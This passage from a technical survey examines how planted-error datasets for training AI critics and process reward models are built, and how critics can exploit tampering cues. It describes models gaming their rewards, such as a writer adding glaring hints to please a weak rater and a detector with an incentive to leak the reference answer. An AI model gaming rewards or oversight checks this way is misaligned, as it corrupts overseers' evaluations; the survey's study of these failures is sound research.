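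When an error is planted in a step-by-step solution, a program can sometimes update everything after it exactly. Chi and Wang (2026) do this for logical reasoning in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, so it needs training examples in which the first wrong step is known.

Their pipeline starts with a correct chain of reasoning in symbolic form. It replaces one intermediate step with an error that suits the rule used there, such as applying the rule backwards. A symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, then recomputes every later step as if the wrong step were true. In the bakery problem from earlier, this would turn the planted error into the natural one, and no step would contradict the one before it.

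The pipeline also checks that the altered step is wrong. Suppose the original step concludes that Anna is a student and the altered one concludes that she is a person. If the earlier facts imply that she is a person, the altered step is not an error, and the pipeline rejects it. For structural errors, such as a rule used in the wrong direction, it checks the structure of the step instead of the conclusion, because the conclusion might happen to be true.

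Finally, the pipeline translates the correct and flawed chains into ordinary language, using the same background, names and vocabulary for both. This is equivalent to rewriting both groups.

Chi and Wang tested the data by training a scorer on it to pick one of eight solutions that a base model wrote for each problem. On seven logical reasoning benchmarks, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with a scorer built from Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with one built from Qwen2.5 7B. The best competing scorers, trained on other step-by-step data, did only slightly worse, at 0.575 and 0.610. The training also helped a little with finding errors in mathematics, where the Llama model's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100.

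These gains can't be attributed to the recomputation, because the main experiments don't include a scorer trained on the same errors with the later steps left unchanged. The errors also come from a fixed set of templates, so a model could still learn patterns specific to those templates.

No prover can recompute a research paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to plant errors in 623 papers accepted at a machine learning conference. The models listed each paper's main claims and for each one planted an error meant to undermine it. The instructions required a conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings, and the models could change several passages to keep the error consistent.

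This takes less work than rewriting a whole paper, but it leaves more cues. The altered passages may differ in style from the rest of the paper, which its human authors wrote. Some passages also still fit the original because the pipeline doesn't update them. After planting an error, it asks a model which other passages the error affects, such as a stated running time that no longer matches an altered algorithm, and records them so that a reviewer who points to one gets credit.

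For code, Qi and colleagues come closest to a working version of the checking step. In *WITNESSGYM*, a coding agent plants each bug in code that an existing test runs. The pipeline rebuilds the project and reruns the test, and if the test doesn't expose the bug, the agent tries again. The agent then reworks the surrounding code by changing which functions call one another, how data moves between them, or how the program branches. After each change, the pipeline reruns the same test and reverts the change if it made the bug disappear.

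The 1,300 cases cost about $16,500, or just under $13 each, and two language models could barely tell the resulting patches from historical ones. But this procedure covers only part of what a critic's data would need. A test that still fails shows that the planted bug survived, but not whether the reworking added a second bug elsewhere. The benchmark also didn't need reworked correct code, because every case in it contains a bug.

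A developer would have to apply the same changes to the correct programs and avoid making too many. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, wrote a test that exposed the bug in 80% of cases after one round of reworking but in only 59% after ten. Heavily reworked code is harder to reason about, and a critic trained on it would see more tangled programs than the model under review is likely to write.

### When the planted error disappears

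Rewriting an output can remove the planted error without anyone noticing, leaving the output wrongly labeled "flawed". This risk is specific to rewriting, because in ordinary tampering a person has just inserted the error and can see it.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how long such a fault can stay hidden. The study measured how well language models choose the more faithful of two answers about a text. For the Turkish part, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a true and a false answer about each text. A five-token limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts also cut off DeepSeek's answers.

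None of the false answers was usable. Of these, 81.0% were the start of a pleasantry such as "of course", 12.2% were exact copies of the true answer, and 6.8% were other fragments. But one judge, GLM-5.2, chose the true answer 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English, which looked like a weakness in Turkish.

Ballı's checks all seemed to confirm this. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and GLM's published training details suggested an explanation. When Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which suggested that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing specifically. Ballı found the fault only after reading some of the answers. With the limit corrected, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were valid, and GLM scored 100% on them.

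Those checks all examined the judges' behaviour, but the fault was in the material the judges had read. A critic project could make the same mistake. If rewriting removed some of the planted errors, the critic's recall would fall. A developer might then conclude that rewriting had made the errors subtler, as intended.

Errors that vanish in rewriting do more harm in training than in testing. Suppose a rewriter has silently corrected `<=` to `<`, but the reference still describes a bug that makes meetings starting at ten clash with those ending at ten. A critic then loses reward for correctly passing the program and gains reward for reporting the bug that was removed. Even a few per cent of such examples would teach a critic to report bugs that aren't there.

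Edits made by a fixed rule can be checked by comparing the result with the original text. Ballı set out to change the first number in each of 50 sentences but deliberately skipped 20 of them, and the comparison caught all 20. It served as a test oracle, the software-testing term for a procedure that decides whether an output is right. A free rewrite has no such oracle, because every line may differ from the original whether or not the error is still there.

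Developers can recover some of this by checking in two stages. Before the rewrite, they compare the tampered output with the original to confirm that it changed. After the rewrite, if the output is a program, they run it to check that the flawed version still behaves like the tampered program on every test input, and that the correct version still behaves like the original. This catches errors the rewrite introduced as well as planted errors it removed, but only if the inputs are well chosen. In the repeated-list example, the correct and tampered functions print the same result, so the test has to append something to one of the lists to tell them apart.

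For prose, somebody has to read the outputs. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 for each combination of writer, language and prompt before computing any statistics. The number needed to see at least one bad item with confidence C, when a share p of the items are bad, is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

It takes 13 items to have a 99% chance of finding at least one bad one if 30% are bad, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. A sample of 20 will therefore reveal a broken pipeline but could easily miss a rewriter that occasionally corrects an error. Ballı also recommends reporting average lengths, which would have exposed the Turkish fault because the broken answers averaged about two words and the corrected ones 20.

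### Errors that the current critic misses

Rewriting does not make absurd mistakes less obvious, so developers need another remedy for those. To avoid such mistakes, CriticGPT's contractors had to plant bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues report that this adversarial tampering made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for the researchers.

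The method's weakness is that it favors bugs the current critic misses. Suppose contractors write equal numbers of two kinds of bug, and the critic catches the first kind 90% of the time and the second 30%. Under the one-in-three rule, 27% of the first kind pass and 97% of the second, so the second kind makes up 78% of the accepted bugs. This is useful if the critic most needs practice with the second kind. But the new proportions depend on what the old critic missed, and the model under review may make mostly bugs of the first kind.

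Planted errors that are actually harmless pass this test most easily, because a critic can't describe a bug that doesn't exist. Suppose 5% of the intended bugs are harmless and the critic catches real ones 80% of the time. About 49% of the real bugs and nearly all the harmless ones pass, so the harmless share of the accepted data roughly doubles, to 10%.

Xi and colleagues applied a stricter filter to their research papers. A fresh copy of the model that had planted the error first judged whether the error was too easy. If it wasn't, the copy read the altered paper, was told that one of the paper's claims no longer held, and tried to find the error. The pipeline discarded every error the copy found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's passed the filter.

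Because so few errors passed, invalid ones could have made up a large share of those that did. If 1% of GPT-5's errors had been invalid and all of those had passed, they would have made up about one in seven of the errors that remained. This doesn't seem to have happened, since pairs of machine learning researchers checked a sample of 29 papers with errors from each model and judged 57 of the 58 errors valid.

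The surviving errors were hard to find. GPT-5, the best of the five reviewers, located 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. Every reviewer, including the three from other developers, located fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. GPT-5's errors may have been harder to find because they were selected more strictly, though GPT-5 may also be better at planting errors.

### Training the error-writer

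An adversarial contractor works against a critic that stays fixed until the developers replace it. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues instead train the error-writer and the detector together. Both are the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with different prompts. The writer produces a complete but wrong solution to a math problem, and the detector writes a report on its errors. A third model, which isn't trained, uses the report to try to correct the solution.

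Each reward has a main part and a secondary part, combined as

reward = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary).

The writer is rewarded mainly for producing a wrong answer in the right format, and secondarily for defeating the detector and the corrector. A wrong solution earns about 0.6 if the others catch it and about 1 if they don't. A correct solution earns at most 0.05. The detector is rewarded mainly for a correct verdict, and secondarily for a report that lets the corrector reach the right answer.

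Because the writer composes the whole solution, there is no edited line for the detector to find. If the detector learns to spot some other trace, the writer loses reward until it stops leaving that trace.

Zou and colleagues compared this writer with one trained only to produce wrong answers and another also trained to fool a reward model that rated its solutions. They had five models diagnose the errors and then try to correct them. The models failed on 56% of the errors from the hide-and-seek writer, 39% of those from the writer trained against the reward model, and 27% of those from the writer trained only to produce wrong answers.

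The two simpler methods also produced obvious artifacts. In 31.9% of its solutions, the writer with no opponent reasoned correctly and then changed the final answer. The writer trained against the rater put explicit hints or glaring mistakes into 94.6% of its solutions, even though its prompt told it to avoid trivial errors. This was apparently because the rater gave high scores to solutions that admitted an error or went wrong after a correct start. So training against a weak judge can create cues. The hide-and-seek writer avoided both faults in 92.6% of its solutions.

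The detector improved too, but the evidence for this is weaker. The five models corrected 36–53% of the errors using their own diagnoses and 66–70% using the trained detector's reports. All of these errors came from the writer that the detector had trained against, and none were natural. The comparison also covers only wrong solutions, so it gives no false alarm rate.

The detector could also see the reference answer, which a critic normally doesn't have. Since its reward rises when the corrector succeeds, it has an incentive to put the right answer in its report. That would help the corrector a great deal even if the detector couldn't find the faulty step.

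When a writer and detector train together, the writer's errors can also become less like ordinary mistakes, because its reward doesn't depend on whether a model trying to answer correctly would make the same error. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors that resemble natural ones, but leave this to future work. One way would be to add a reward for errors that a classifier can't tell from natural ones. This would need a good supply of natural errors, which developers usually lack.

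### Harmless edits and several tamperers

Harmless edits, which are useful for testing a critic, can also go into its training data as correct examples. In the invented training set, the spacing change is 16 times as common in flawed outputs as in correct ones. If tamperers make harmless edits to some of the correct outputs and leave the same traces, this ratio falls quickly:

| Share of correct outputs with a harmless edit | Correct outputs with the cue | Ratio |
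|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16 |
| One in five | 20% | 4 |
| Half | 42.5% | 1.9 |
| All | 80% | 1 |

Editing every correct output makes the cue useless for spotting errors, but the critic then never trains on unedited correct outputs, which are most of what it will see in use. Adding natural errors solves this. If the training data contain equal numbers of unedited correct outputs, correct outputs with harmless edits, natural errors and planted errors, the cue is equally common among flawed and correct outputs, and half of each are unedited.

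Harmless edits can't expose a critic that uses the cue only to decide where to look, and they don't train it to stop. Tamperers could add harmless edits elsewhere in the flawed outputs as decoys, but a few are not enough. If six lines are marked and the critic can examine ten closely, it will examine all six. The marks stop helping the critic only when they cover a large part of the program, and rewriting the whole output marks every line.

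Each harmless edit takes roughly as much work as an extra tampering job, plus a check that the edit is harmless. An automatic formatter can remove cues in layout alone with much less work. It standardises spacing, quotation marks and line breaks in both groups without changing what the code does. Developers would also have to run it on the outputs the critic reviews.

Using several tamperers makes each one's personal habits a weaker cue. Suppose ten contractors plant equal numbers of bugs, and each has a habit that appears in 80% of their own bugs and 5% of everything else. Any one habit then appears in 12.5% of planted errors and 5% of correct outputs, a ratio of 2.5. A critic that flagged every output with at least one of the ten habits would catch 87% of the bugs, but it would also flag the 40% of correct outputs that contain one by chance.

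Adding tamperers dilutes the cues only if their habits also turn up by accident in the model's own code. If each contractor had a habit that the model under review never shows, a critic that learned all ten habits would still catch 80% of the bugs with no false alarms. Adding tamperers also doesn't remove what they have in common, such as working from the same instructions or being people who edit a model's code. Developers should still hold back one tamperer's errors for testing.

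### Showing the tamperer real errors

Tamperers might plant more typical errors if they had typical errors to copy. Eslamloo and Roy (2026) tried this in *RXSynth* with Java methods that crash while running. From four collections of real bugs, they extracted 170 pairs, each consisting of a faulty method and the developers' corrected version. They showed a language model one or two of these pairs with the changed lines marked, and asked for a new pair with the same kind of mistake and a similar length, but different names and logic, and no comments referring to the bug.

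The model writes both the faulty and the corrected method, so neither contains a patch by another author. The researchers compared the structure of six models' output with that of real methods and used the closest match, Claude Opus 4.7, to produce the 4,275 pairs in the final collection. On a sample of 500, a separate program ran the code and confirmed that the correction removed the intended fault in 84.2% of cases.

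GPT-4o had earlier generated pairs from written descriptions of each type of crash, without real examples. About the same share were valid, but the methods were shorter and simpler than real ones. To separate the effect of the examples from the change of model, Eslamloo and Roy ran one generator with and without examples and size targets on the most common type of crash. The methods it wrote with them were closer to the real ones.

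Real examples also helped where instructions had failed. In one category, the right correction removes an unwanted exception, but GPT-4o kept writing "corrections" that added one, and only 36.0% of its pairs were valid. Prohibiting this pattern in the prompt and changing one of the automatic filters together raised the figure to 58.7%. Of the 62 pairs that were still invalid, 59 contained the prohibited pattern. With real examples, 81.1% of pairs were valid.

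Even so, the generated methods differ from real ones. The model shortened examples of more than about 20 statements, dropping branches, loops and other surrounding code while keeping the bug. A critic trained on such data would practice finding typical bugs in unusually tidy code. Eslamloo and Roy also didn't train detectors on the pairs generated without examples, so they show that real examples make planted errors look more realistic, but not that detectors learn more from those errors.

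When shown one real method at a time, detectors trained on the new pairs ranked a faulty method above a corrected one only 55–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on real pairs did no better, so the synthetic data may not be the cause of the poor results. A single method may contain too little information about how the rest of the program uses it.

Detectors given both versions did better, but partly because the faulty version was often shorter. CodeBERT and CodeT5 identified the faulty version in 70.4% and 74.8% of real pairs. A rule that called the shorter version faulty scored 84.7%, because developers often repair a crash by adding a check. On the 36 pairs in which the correction didn't add any code, CodeBERT and CodeT5 scored close to chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored above 94%.

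This length difference also occurs in real corrections, so it isn't a tampering artifact, but it matters to anyone who trains a critic on pairs. If a tamperer imitates real bugs by deleting checks, the flawed version will usually be shorter, and a critic that compares the two versions can use length to identify it, though one that reads a single output at a time can't.

A real error that a tamperer has copied is also no longer a fair test, because the critic has trained on imitations of it. Eslamloo and Roy could measure this effect because they recorded which real bugs had inspired each synthetic pair. One of their simpler detectors, a random forest, ranked a faulty method above a corrected one 83% of the time when the training data included imitations of the test bugs. Without those imitations, it was no better than the other detectors. Their real bugs came from human developers, but for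 a critic that reviews a language model's work, the examples should be that model's own mistakes, and the easiest ones to collect are those that people have already noticed.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cues it removes | Cues it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-output rewriting | Breaks in style, and leftover text that contradicts the error if the rewriter updates it | Absurd mistakes, favourite errors, differences between tasks | A rewrite of every output in both groups, and a check that each error survived |
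| Recomputing later steps | Later steps that contradict the error | Habits in the choice of errors and of steps to spoil | Low for arithmetic and formal logic, but needs a program that can work out the consequences |
| Automatic formatting | Spacing and other layout | Everything except layout | Almost nothing, but has to continue in use |
| Adversarial tampering | Many absurd mistakes, and cues that the current critic uses | Cues that the critic has not yet learned | More work per error, many discarded errors, and a bias towards the critic's blind spots and harmless "bugs" |
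| A trained error-writer | Local edits and obvious mistakes | Oddities that the writer and detector both overlook | Reinforcement learning for two roles, with errors that may drift away from natural ones |
| Harmless edits as correct examples | The link between signs of editing and the "flawed" label | Comments that the planted bug made false, and marks that show where to look | About one extra tampering job for each harmless edit |
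| Several tamperers | Much of the value of personal habits | Anything the tamperers share | Recruitment, and one tamperer's errors held back for testing |
| Real errors as examples | Some unrealistic errors and code structure | Shortened code, and any bias in the set of real errors | A supply of real errors that can no longer serve as test cases |
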